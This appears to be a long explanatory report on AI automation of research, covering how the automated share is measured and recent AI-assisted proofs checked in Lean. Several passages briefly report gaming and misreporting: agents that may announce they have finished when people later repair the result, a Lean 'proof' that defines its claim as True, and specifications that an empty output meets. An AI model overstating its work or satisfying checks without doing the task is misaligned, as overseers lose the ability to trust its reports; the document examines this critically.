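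Giving an agent more time isn't enough to solve this. In the Carnegie Mellon test, DeepSeek V4 Pro spent an average of 19.5 hours on each problem and did poorly, while GPT-6 Astra did best with a median of 1.3 hours.

AI also lacks knowledge that people rarely write down. Participants in the laboratory trial, including those with AI, rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because watching someone work teaches things that text leaves out. Experienced researchers have similar unwritten knowledge about how much evidence a good paper needs, and Kirgis and colleagues' agents were weakest in this area. Physical access is a separate obstacle, since even an AI that knew exactly how to handle the cells would need a person or a robot to do it.

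### Will judgement stay human?

Anthropic says people still have an advantage in research judgement, such as deciding which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach, but it has some evidence that this advantage is shrinking. It looked at 129 moments when its researchers, working with Claude on open-ended problems, went off track before recovering. Claude models saw the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and the best model of April 2026 won 64%.

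Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so these figures don't mean that AI usually makes better choices than researchers. On 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models won about 20% of the time. A model that won 64% of the time after bad choices and 20% after good ones would win most of the time overall only if researchers chose badly in more than two-thirds of all decisions.

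The increase from 51% to 64% is better evidence because it compares models on the same kind of decision. But nobody carried out the models' suggestions, and in Si and colleagues' experiment, AI ideas that had looked better than human ones lost their lead when people tried them. The judge was also a Claude model and may have preferred suggestions that resembled its own.

Chen and colleagues tested a broader kind of judgement, choosing a research direction. In 30 runs the agents started from a researcher's idea, and in another 30 they chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, so researchers' advice on where to begin may add little when people have already defined the problem and how results are scored. Much judgement is left when people have defined only the question, as the results from Kirgis and colleagues' agents show.

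Anthropic suggests that AI may eventually acquire research taste, as it did the ability to explain jokes. This seems likely for decisions whose results arrive quickly, since developers can measure the results and train models to decide better. It is less clear for choosing research problems, because a laboratory may not know for ten years whether it picked a good one, and, as Musslick and colleagues argue, which problems are good partly depends on what people value.

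Anthropic also argues that AI could speed up research greatly without good taste, because most progress in AI is incremental and setting the direction is only a small part of the work. If that part took 5% of research hours and AI did everything else, the effective workforce could be up to 20 times the human one, even if research required the tasks in fixed proportions. But people currently do more than set the direction. At Anthropic, for example, human review of code has become a bottleneck because Claude writes so much of it.

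### The evidence by stage

| Stage | What AI has done | Comparison with people | Who does the work now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature | Wrote reviews that impressed experts | Final papers cited a third to a half as many works | AI alone, on a question people set |
| Choice of question | Almost no direct tests | None | People |
| Hypotheses | Found better training methods than 28 researchers proposed | People had one attempt per idea, AI about 150 per problem | AI alone if a computer can score the results, otherwise people with AI |
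| Design | Closed 97% of a performance gap in one project, but ran weak tests on open questions | Two researchers closed 23% | AI alone if a computer can score the results, otherwise people with AI |
| Physical experiments | Advised novices, 5.2% of whom completed the core tasks | 6.6% without AI | People, with AI as adviser |
| Code and analysis | Up to 100% on CORE-Bench and 68% on Terminal-Bench-Science | People reproduced papers about twice as fast with AI | Mostly AI, on tasks people set |
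| Interpretation | 57 out of 100 on SciWorkBench | Experts rejected the conclusions of both test papers | People, with AI help |
| Writing | 0.65 for likeness to human papers, given the findings | Experts gave its own papers 1 and 2 out of 4 for clarity | AI drafts, people revise |
| Checking | Would have caught a third of the bugs behind past incidents | Found many of the experts' objections but misjudged their importance | People, with AI as second reader |

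## How is the automated share measured?

Tests of individual stages show which research tasks AI can do, but not how much of research those tasks make up. Companies often publish the share of code written by AI, which is easier to measure. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, and The Decoder puts the share above 90% if scripts and experiments count too. Neither figure is the automated share of research, because research produces more than code, and AI may write a lot of code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand.

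### One working week, several percentages

Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week and spends 20 of them on coding, 10 on design and 10 on writing. AI then takes over all the coding, and she spends 20 hours on design and 20 on writing. The AI writes eight times as much code as she used to. She costs $4,000 a week and the AI costs $500. Someone could then give any of these figures for the share of the work that AI does:

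| What the share counts | AI's share |
|---|---|
| Kinds of task (one of three) | 33% |
| Hours before automation (20 of 40) | 50% |
| Hours in her new week | 0% |
| Present output, in the hours it would take by hand (160 of 200) | 80% |
| Spending ($500 of $4,500) | 11% |

The automated share in the formula for effective researchers should be measured from hours worked before automation. If research requires the three tasks in fixed proportions, the researcher now does twice as much design and writing, so she can use only twice as much code and her output doubles. The formula also gives a doubling at an automated share of 50%. At 80% it would give a fivefold gain, because surplus code would be counted as useful. The error is larger at σ = 0.5, where using 80% would put the ceiling at 25 times her old output instead of 4 times.

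Measuring the share by the hours researchers spent on each task before automation can also mislead. Eight AI researchers interviewed by Epoch AI in 2024 described forming hypotheses as quick and implementing them as slow, but considered both crucial. If hypotheses take 5% of the time and AI does everything else, the formula gives a twentyfold gain, which assumes that people who spend twenty times as long on hypotheses will produce twenty times as many good ones. But a researcher who finds one good hypothesis in two hours a week may well not find twenty in forty hours.

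A commenter on Redwood Research's blog objects to the idea of a "fraction of work done by AIs", because a company that has AI does different work. Using the old list of tasks and the old hours solves the problem of surplus code, but not of new human tasks. If the researcher spends 8 hours a week supervising the AI, she has 32 left for design and writing, and her output rises by only 60%. With fixed proportions, an automated share of 37.5% would produce the same gain, even though AI does all the coding that used to fill half her week.

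### Rating a list of tasks

The most direct way to measure the automated share is to list the tasks, decide which ones AI can do and add up their hours. Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho of Epoch AI published a list for AI research in June 2026. It has more than sixty tasks in six categories, which they compiled from the literature and their own brainstorming. They rated each task from 0 to 5 by how far they think current AI automates it. According to Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), they named the list after a US Department of Labor database that breaks about 1,000 occupations into tasks and skills.

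Denain, Kwon and Ho call this a first attempt and ask for corrections. Because the list is public, readers can dispute the rating of a particular task. But the ratings are the judgement of three people, and calculating an automated share from them would also require the hours spent on each task and a rule for which ratings count as automated. If every task were rated 3, the average would be 60% of the maximum, although a person would still be closely involved in all of them.

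Marina Favaro and Phillie Wright described Anthropic's R&D Automation Index in September 2026. According to Tadepalli, they sorted the company's research on its models into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it and rated how far AI had automated it. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that they drew on Slack messages and other internal records and used Epoch's scale.

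On this scale, AI at level 3 "collaborates", doing large portions of a task under close human direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At level 5 it would find a problem, decide what to do, and develop, test and deploy a solution without human involvement. In August 2026, 26% of the work was at level 4, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

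The automated share depends on what counts as automated. If AI has to do the whole task without a person, the share is zero. If supervision counts as a separate human task and takes a fifth of the time the task used to take, AI does four-fifths of the 26%, or about 21% of all the work. The 64% or more of the work at level 3 can be split in the same way. If AI does a third of that work and people can leave that third to it, the automated share rises to about 42%. With fixed proportions, these three readings of the index imply that AI increases the number of effective researchers by 0%, 26% or 73%.

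If the index uses recent data on staff time, it understates the automated share, because AI has already cut the hours people spend on automated tasks. For example, if a group of tasks used to take half of all hours and AI cuts that time by three-quarters, the group accounts for only 20% of the new total.

Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method. Internal messages could easily make an AI's contribution look more complete than it was, for instance if an agent announced that it had finished and someone later repaired the result without mentioning it. Anthropic has published neither the list of tasks nor the individual ratings, so outsiders can't recalculate the index with different weights or a stricter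 rule.

The index also measures what Anthropic uses AI for, whereas the formula depends on what AI can do. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call these automation and automatability. They point out that people may keep doing automatable research because a technology spreads slowly or because regulation requires people to do it. Some of the rise from under 1% to 26% may therefore reflect staff learning to hand over work that earlier models could have done.

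### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI measures its progress against a milestone instead of estimating a share. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it said it had built an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the system and still set the research priorities.

OpenAI did the measuring itself, and its results show that an agent can succeed at a task without automating it. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the 4-to-8-hour tasks at which agents succeeded still needed human intervention. If agents succeeded at 80 of 100 such tasks, they would have done fewer than 40 alone.

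An intervention could be a one-line correction or an afternoon of repairs, so the human hours that remain could vary widely. Staff also presumably give agents tasks that seem likely to work. Estimating an automated share from these results would require knowing how much of OpenAI's research consists of tasks like these.

### From task length to an automated share

Tadepalli's method uses models' 50% time horizons instead of a list of research tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures these horizons in the hours a skilled person would need. Tadepalli assumes that a model can do every task up to its time horizon and none that are longer. The automated share is then the fraction of research hours that people spend on tasks within the horizon. If a laboratory spends 30% of its hours on tasks that take up to four hours each, a model with a four-hour horizon can automate 30% of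 the laboratory's research.

The estimate of how hours are spread across tasks is based on 96 of METR's own tasks, which skilled people completed under timed conditions. Three-quarters of these tasks took less than 1.3 hours, but the few that took more than four hours account for 74% of the total time.

Above four hours, Tadepalli assumes a *Pareto tail*, which means that each doubling of task length cuts the share of hours in still longer tasks by the same proportion. For a horizon of h hours, where h is at least 4, his estimates give

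1 − α = 0.74 × (h/4)^(−1.31)

Each doubling of the horizon then automates about 60% of the remaining human-only work:

| Time horizon | Human-only share | Automated share |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 74% | 26% |
| 8 hours | 30% | 70% |
| 16 hours | 12% | 88% |
| 32 hours | 5% | 95% |

Tadepalli uses only the rate at which the human-only share shrinks. This is safer because changing the required success rate, say from 50% to 80%, greatly changes the horizon but not how fast it doubles.

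### Is 88% believable?

METR found that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model it tested in early 2026, could work for at least 16 hours. Under the equation, that corresponds to an automated share of at least 88%. Anthropic's index, measured some months later, puts the share of work that Claude leads at 26%. At σ = 0.5, the ceiling is 69 times the human workforce using 88% and 1.8 times using 26%.

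The rates of change also differ. METR's time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that pace, the equation implies that the human-only share shrinks by about 70% in six months. In Anthropic's index, the work below level 4 shrank by only about a quarter between February and August. Slow adoption could explain part of the difference, but there are also good reasons to doubt the 70% figure.

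AI fails at some short tasks too. Changing the liquid in a dish of cells takes a few minutes, but a language model can't do it without a robot. Suppose 20% of a laboratory's hours go to tasks that AI can't do whatever their length, and the equation holds for the rest. A 16-hour horizon then gives an automated share of 70%. The next doubling of the horizon removes only 19% of the work still left to humans, because most of that work is in the 20% that AI can't do.

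METR's tasks also differ from ordinary research in that they have automatic scoring, a clearly defined scope and little outside context. METR rates tasks on sixteen signs of "messiness", and its tasks have 3.2 of them on average and never more than eight. METR chose the mix of long and short tasks to suit what it wanted to test, so the mix doesn't reflect how researchers spend their time. Tadepalli compares this mix with 246 real issues from open-source software projects, where tasks longer than four hours took up only 32% of the total time. That sample is also biased, because METR had asked the developers for issues that would take at most two hours.

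There is very little data on the long tasks that matter most. Only 15 of the 96 tasks took more than four hours, and the longest took 18.5. METR's full set has 31 tasks with estimated lengths of eight hours or more, but people have completed only five of them under timed conditions. Tadepalli leaves out the others, so the long tasks in his sample may be unusually easy. His plausible exponents range from 0.52 to 1.87, so doubling the horizon could automate between 30% and 73% of the remaining work. If the same 74% of the work is left to automate at the start, a 16-hour horizon would give an automated share between 64% and 94%.

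METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. The measurements therefore become unreliable in the range where small changes in the human-only share have the largest effects. If the Pareto assumption held, a rise in the horizon from 16 to 64 hours would multiply the ceiling by about 38 at σ = 0.5, but there are hardly any measured tasks in that range to test the assumption. The 88% figure is probably best treated as a rough estimate for tidy computer tasks that a program can score.

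### Budgets, timesheets and speed

Budgets and timesheets are another source of evidence. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking how researchers divide their time and how much of AI research spending goes to capital. Financial records are harder to embellish than ratings, but spending is a poor measure of the automated share. If the price of AI halved in the example of the 40-hour week, AI's share of spending would fall from 11% to 6%, although it would still do all the coding. An AI company's capital spending also includes computing power for experiments, which doesn't replace anyone's work.

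Timesheets are more useful if they start before AI arrived. They would then show the researcher's coding time falling from 20 hours to none and her time on other work doubling, which is enough to calculate the 50% automated share.

Cunningham and colleagues want AI companies to publish their spending on each research input and the share of technical advances that AI produces. That share would measure output, but someone would have to decide who gets the credit. If AI proposes a new training method and a person designs the experiment that shows it works, neither could have produced the advance alone.

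An outside organisation can also measure how much research has sped up. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between August and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI use, though with great uncertainty.

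Even an exact measure of speed would not be enough to determine the automated share. Suppose AI had doubled Anthropic's research input. This would imply an automated share of 50% with fixed proportions, or 29% at σ = 0.5. The share could also be zero, if AI made everyone twice as fast at everything without taking over any task completely. This is plausible, because staff told METR that AI mostly assisted them and made few fully autonomous contributions. In informal polls, employees estimated that AI made them up to 12 times as fast. METR considered this very weak evidence, since people had answered with little effort and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company equally.

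The review shows both the value and the limits of outside access. METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. But Anthropic could remove confidential information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepts that this makes the work harder to check, but he argues in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details could have helped other companies go faster. METR also needed Anthropic's invitation to do the review. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the public evidence on automated AI research as almost fully dependent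 on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies.

### Measuring another science

Nearly all of this evidence is about AI research, so other fields, such as cell biology, would need a different measure. As a first step, Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) analyses 207,000 research sessions with Claude and compares scientific fields and research tasks. But records of AI use don't include the hours scientists spend at the bench without it, so a large number of sessions on data analysis could correspond to 2% of a field's work or to 40%.

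An independent measure could begin with time diaries from laboratories that use little AI. Collecting them is fairly urgent, because there will be fewer such laboratories every year and people remember poorly how they used to spend their time. The diaries should cover routine work, such as ordering materials and repairing equipment, which scientists might leave out if asked to list the stages of a project.

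The organisers would then draw a random sample of tasks in proportion to the hours they take and have AI attempt them without human help. Because the sample is weighted by hours, the pass rate is an estimate of the automated share. If AI passed 60 of 200 tasks, the estimate would be 30%, plus or minus about six percentage points. The AI would need the same background information as a new member of the laboratory, and a robot for physical tasks. It might be worth publishing separate results for the robots that laboratories already have and for the best ones available.

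Specialists would grade the results without knowing whether a person or AI had produced them. They would need a sample of human work for comparison, because scientists also make mistakes. Some errors would show up only when another laboratory repeated the experiment, so part of the grading might take months. The organisers would also have to limit cost and the number of attempts. An AI that succeeds once in ten tries has automated a task only if it can also identify which try succeeded.

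A single pass rate would still hide tasks that AI does correctly most of the time. Anthropic's Economic Index report of January 2026, which covers occupations in general, instead weights each task by Claude's success rate and by the task's importance to the job. That avoids a sharp line between success and failure, but a 70% success rate doesn't necessarily mean that AI has automated 70% of a task. If a person has to check every attempt, AI may save much less than 70% of the work.

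The organisers should not depend on an AI developer for money or permission to publish. They could release the hours, the grades and most of the tasks, and keep some tasks secret so that developers couldn't train models on them. Repeating the test every year with the original hours would show how fast the automated share was growing. The organisers would also need new diaries to find out how much time scientists were spending on tasks that didn't exist before, such as supervising the AI.

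## Why has mathematics moved faster?

A computer can sometimes check AI's work in mathematics in a day, whereas specialists could take months to grade a fair sample of its work in cell biology. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers, which he had found with Claude. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of computer code, far more than anyone could read. Two organisations that specialise in computer-checked mathematics certified it as correct a day later, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

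Research takes less effort to check in mathematics than in almost any other field. This is probably a large part of why AI has got further in mathematics than in most sciences, though mathematics has other advantages too.

### What a proof checker does

Mathematicians usually write proofs in a mixture of ordinary language and symbols, and they skip steps they expect readers to fill in. A *formal proof* includes every step and is written in a programming language such as Lean. A program called a *proof assistant* checks that each step follows from earlier steps, theorems that already have formal proofs, or a few basic axioms.

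For example, to state formally that the sum of two even numbers is even, someone first has to define an even number as one that equals 2 × k for some whole number k. The claim then becomes that if a = 2k and b = 2m, there is a whole number n for which a + b = 2n. Someone proving this can choose n = k + m, and the computer confirms from the rules of arithmetic that 2k + 2m = 2(k + m). If they chose n = k × m instead, the computer would reject the proof.

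The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, which turns one complex number (a number with a real part and an imaginary part) into another. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly ½. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe how they added the theory of this function to Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, along with a formal statement of the hypothesis. The formal statement also has to exclude the number 1. The function has no true value there, but Mathlib assigns one because functions in Lean must have a value everywhere.

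Anyone who wants to know what the 17 million lines prove therefore only has to read this statement and the definitions behind it. A small part of Lean called the *kernel* checks the rest. It applies the same rules to every proof, so it doesn't matter whether the author is a famous mathematician or an AI model that is usually wrong.

The kernel is software and could have bugs, but programmers have written versions of it in several languages. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another. Several versions accepted Alpöge's proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, also ran all 175,187 of its files himself. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that he found no assumptions in the main theorems beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

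Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, had posted four questions to ask about any such proof only eight days before Alpöge's announcement. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, lists them:

- Does the formal statement match the informal one?
- Does the code compile?
- Does it prove the stated theorem?
- Does it rely on a bug in the kernel?

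Software can do most of the work on the code and the kernel, but a person has to decide whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant. PostQuantum describes a case from June 2026 in which someone advertised a Lean proof that P = NP, which would mean that computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. The project had defined its main proposition as "True", which Lean can easily verify.

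### Thirty attempts at a proof

A reliable checker can make an unreliable AI useful. Suppose a model proves theorems of a certain difficulty in 10% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent. The chance that 30 attempts include at least one correct proof is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. The checker automatically discards the failures, about 27 on average, so people see only proofs that work.

Without a checker, someone must read all 30 proofs to find every correct one. A reader who stops at the first correct proof still reads about ten on average. If reading a proof takes a fifth as long as finding one by hand, reading ten takes twice as long as doing the work without AI. The model would have to succeed more than 20% of the time to save its users any time.

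Readers also make mistakes, and these matter more as attempts become cheaper. Suppose a referee recognises every correct proof but also accepts 5% of flawed ones. Out of 30 attempts at a 10% success rate, the referee would accept three correct proofs and one or two flawed ones. For harder theorems with a 1% success rate, the model would need about 300 attempts for a similar chance of success. The referee would then accept three correct proofs and about 15 flawed ones, so most of the accepted proofs would be wrong. Making use of very cheap attempts therefore requires a checker like Lean, which is far more accurate than a careful reader.

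The calculation relies on the attempts being independent. If a theorem is too hard for the model, all 30 attempts fail, and the checker only saves people from reading them.

### Training on the checker's results

Developers can also use a checker to train a model. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a problem many times, and training makes it more likely to repeat the kinds of attempt that succeeded. Every attempt needs a score, and a checker can score millions of proofs, which no team of mathematicians could do.

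AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, learned in this way from proofs in Lean. In 2024, it and a second system for geometry scored 28 out of 42 on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, enough for a silver medal. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand for AlphaProof. According to a timeline from Lean, *Nature* published DeepMind's paper on the result in November 2025, more than a year after the contest.

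By then, OpenAI had reached the gold-medal standard with a score of 35 (*Our First Proof submissions*, 2026). Its team told Sequoia Capital, in *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, that they had preferred general-purpose techniques to specialised mathematical tools. So formal proofs clearly helped to train AlphaProof, but they may have been less important for the general models behind the results of 2026. Many mathematical problems have a known final answer, and comparing a model's answer with it is another easy way to score attempts.

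### From contests to open problems

Progress since the olympiad results has been very fast. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the model had only found existing solutions that the person who runs a website on these problems had missed (The Decoder, *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*). Terence Tao of UCLA, one of the world's best-known mathematicians, thought at the time that AI was most useful for tedious work like searching the literature.

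In February 2026, a challenge called First Proof gave entrants a week to have AI solve ten research questions. Scientific American reported that no model came close to solving them all. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard problems from Epoch AI with answers that a computer can check. The best score on it was about 5% in July 2025, and in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version.

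By then, models were also solving previously unsolved problems. In August, OpenAI published ten results on problems that had been open for at least a decade. The formal proofs contained no uses of "sorry", the word that marks an unproven step in Lean, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026). Willison points out in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) that OpenAI did not mention how many other problems its model had failed to solve.

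The next result was about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether, according to the equations, a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. This is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to find a proof that the fluid can reach infinite speed in a finite time when a smooth outside force acts on it. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and verify it.

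Those 17 hours may matter as much as the 88. Lean has existed since the early 2010s and makes formal proofs easy to check, but writing them by hand was so slow that mathematicians rarely did it for new research. Now that AI can translate proofs into Lean, much more of mathematics can be checked easily. Alpöge's proof alone is probably longer than all the Lean code that people have ever written, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

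### Which results have passed a check?

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so there was roughly one published family for every eleven problems. This ratio is only a rough guide to the model's success rate, because OpenAI chose which results to publish and some may be wrong.

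OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI revised another 14.

By late November, about 42% of the main results had formal proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If each family has one main result, about 156 have a formal proof and 216 still need careful reading. Sutherland expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable, but expects some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

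Later in October, OpenAI announced a proof about Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The proof shows that the theory has a rigorous mathematical foundation, which is half of another Millennium problem. Five outside physicists checked the formal statement and said on 10 November that they were satisfied it matched the problem. But Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they said they did not fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which remained private.

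Formal checks can also leave doubts about the accompanying paper. A study by Anders Hansen's team at the University of Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes doesn't match its written proof, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Someone who reads the paper to learn why the theorem is true could therefore be studying an argument that no computer has checked.

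On the day he released his Riemann proof, Alpöge published a paper with Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. They claim that a fluid can reach infinite speed even without an outside force, a stronger result than OpenAI's. But according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, they have not yet released a numerical data file that the proof needs, so nobody else can fully check it.

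These results had very different standing in late November 2026:

| Result | Formal check | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Outside experts certified the statement and the proof | A readable proof |
| Yang–Mills theory, first half of the problem | Outside physicists confirmed the statement | A public written proof |
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force | OpenAI published a complete Lean proof | A paper that matches it |
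| Navier–Stokes without an outside force | Not yet possible in full | The numerical data |
| The 722 manuscripts | About 42% of main results | Expert review of the rest |

Refereeing takes much longer than any of these checks. The Clay Institute will consider a solution only after the proof has been in print for two years and mathematicians have generally accepted it. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, has not decided whether Alpöge should get the prize, and says the rules date from "a pre-AI era", according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

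A 940-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had no formal check, offers a rough comparison. Alessandro Masullo wrote it without AI, and another mathematician posted it on the day of Alpöge's announcement. Torres reports that readers using AI models found problems in it within hours. Experts were still working through the draft after Lean's developers had certified the much longer proof.

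### What mathematicians still do

People still make many of the decisions about what to work on. OpenAI's staff chose the Millennium problems, and assigned more agents to Navier–Stokes after some agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity. The staff also passed useful ideas from one group of agents to another.

Alpöge had a larger part in his proof. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reports that he chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps in areas where he was not yet an expert.

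AI may soon do this work too. Several mathematicians suspect that the model, rather than anyone at the company, came up with some of the questions in OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, because those questions are very specific or contradict what experts believed. OpenAI didn't answer when *Scientific American* asked about this, according to Infobae.

Explaining the proofs is now a large part of the work. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University who uses AI, told NPR that OpenAI's 166-page Navier–Stokes paper could advance the field after serious rewriting, but that for now it "doesn't teach us much". NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that James Maynard of Oxford also had difficulty gaining any understanding from it. Alpöge admits that his code is "full of garbage" and has promised to write the argument out properly.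 Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has already posted a draft guide to its methods.

Tao places proofs on a range from those that people can read to those that exist only in Lean, and he puts Alpöge's at the Lean-only end. Mathematicians were already nearly certain that the Riemann hypothesis was true. In March 2026, Tao said they valued such problems partly because a solution would probably require a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. If Alpöge's proof contains such ideas, other mathematicians can't use them until someone understands them. Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, wrote after the announcement that work on the hypothesis could now begin.

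How much of mathematics AI has automated therefore depends on what people want from it. Many published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, and they are now established even if nobody ever understands why the hypothesis is true. Suppose that people who only need to know whether a statement is true still have to choose the question and check the formal statement, and that these two tasks used to take 5% of the hours. If tasks combine in fixed proportions, AI could multiply these people's output by up to 20. If people also want to understand the proof, and explaining it used to take another 35% of the hours, the limit is 2.5. These percentages are illustrative, but the difference would persist with any realistic numbers.

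Someone also has to judge which results matter. Buzzard looked at 30 of the manuscripts in his area of number theory and found seven relevant, only one of which had a formal proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut was overwhelmed just going through the summaries, which fill about 40 pages.

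Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) points out that a formal check won't show whether a result is new. It also won't show whether a paper properly credits earlier researchers. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, mathematicians complained about missing credit in the August results. The October manuscripts may give better credit, since Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the ones he looked at cited other people's work more fully. But Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop.

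### Would mathematics have moved fast anyway?

Mathematics also needs no laboratory. A model can try thousands of problems without waiting for cells to grow or for someone to repair a microscope. This must be part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested on two machine-learning questions also needed only computers, and experts rejected both of the agents' papers. The comparison is imperfect because those agents ran on an older model than the one used for OpenAI's manuscripts.

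Mathematics may also have moved faster because models can learn from an enormous number of textbooks and published proofs. But history and law also have vast amounts of text, and no program can check whether a new argument in those fields is right.

Neither the available text nor Lean changed much between February 2026, when models struggled with First Proof, and November, so better models and more computing power must account for much of the sudden progress. Easy checking can better explain why mathematicians have confirmed some of the resulting discoveries within days, while biologists given equally good ideas would still be running experiments.

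The 722 manuscripts are harder to reconcile with the idea that formal checking drives discovery, because more than half of the main results have no formal proof. If Sutherland is right that most of the manuscripts are correct or fixable, the model can often find good proofs without Lean to filter out the bad ones. Formal checking may then matter more for deciding which results to trust than for finding them. One test would be to compare areas of mathematics that Mathlib covers well with areas it hardly covers. If formal checking helps models discover proofs, they should be further ahead in the well-covered areas.

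Mathematics may also have had many problems that needed more work rather than new ideas. The proof of half of the Yang–Mills problem builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped to write the official statement of the problem, believes that with "ten Balabans" mathematicians would have finished this half by the 1990s. He sees no similar starting point for the other half and guesses that a solution is far off. If he is right, AI did the work of about ten very good researchers where ten were enough, and it could add much less on the remaining half.

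### Software has tests instead of proofs

Programming has some of the same advantages, since a computer can run thousands of attempts and keep those that pass a set of tests. But tests cover only the cases that someone thought of. A program that correctly sorts a hundred lists might still fail on one that contains the same number twice. A formal proof covers every possible list. Lean's inventors originally meant it for software, but its chief architect, Leonardo de Moura, points out in *Verified Collaboration* (2025) that programmers still often rely on manual review and partial testing.

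One difficulty is deciding exactly what to prove. If the formal requirement for a sorting program is only that its output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. It is easy to also require that the output contain the same items as the input, but nobody can write a complete formal description of what makes a website easy to use or a data analysis appropriate for its question. Research code written by AI can therefore pass every test while people still have to find out whether it was the right code to write.

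## What do researchers do with the time saved?

The formula for effective researchers assumes that when AI takes over a scientist's coding, she spends the freed hours on tasks AI can't do. She might instead check the AI's code, start a side project or go home earlier. The best evidence on how much time AI saves comes from programmers, and even for them estimates range from a small loss of time to a fourfold gain.

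### Two trials with programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed real tasks from their own projects in advance, and METR decided at random whether they could use the leading AI models of the time for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%. According to Fortune, the developers had expected AI to speed them up, and after the trial they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

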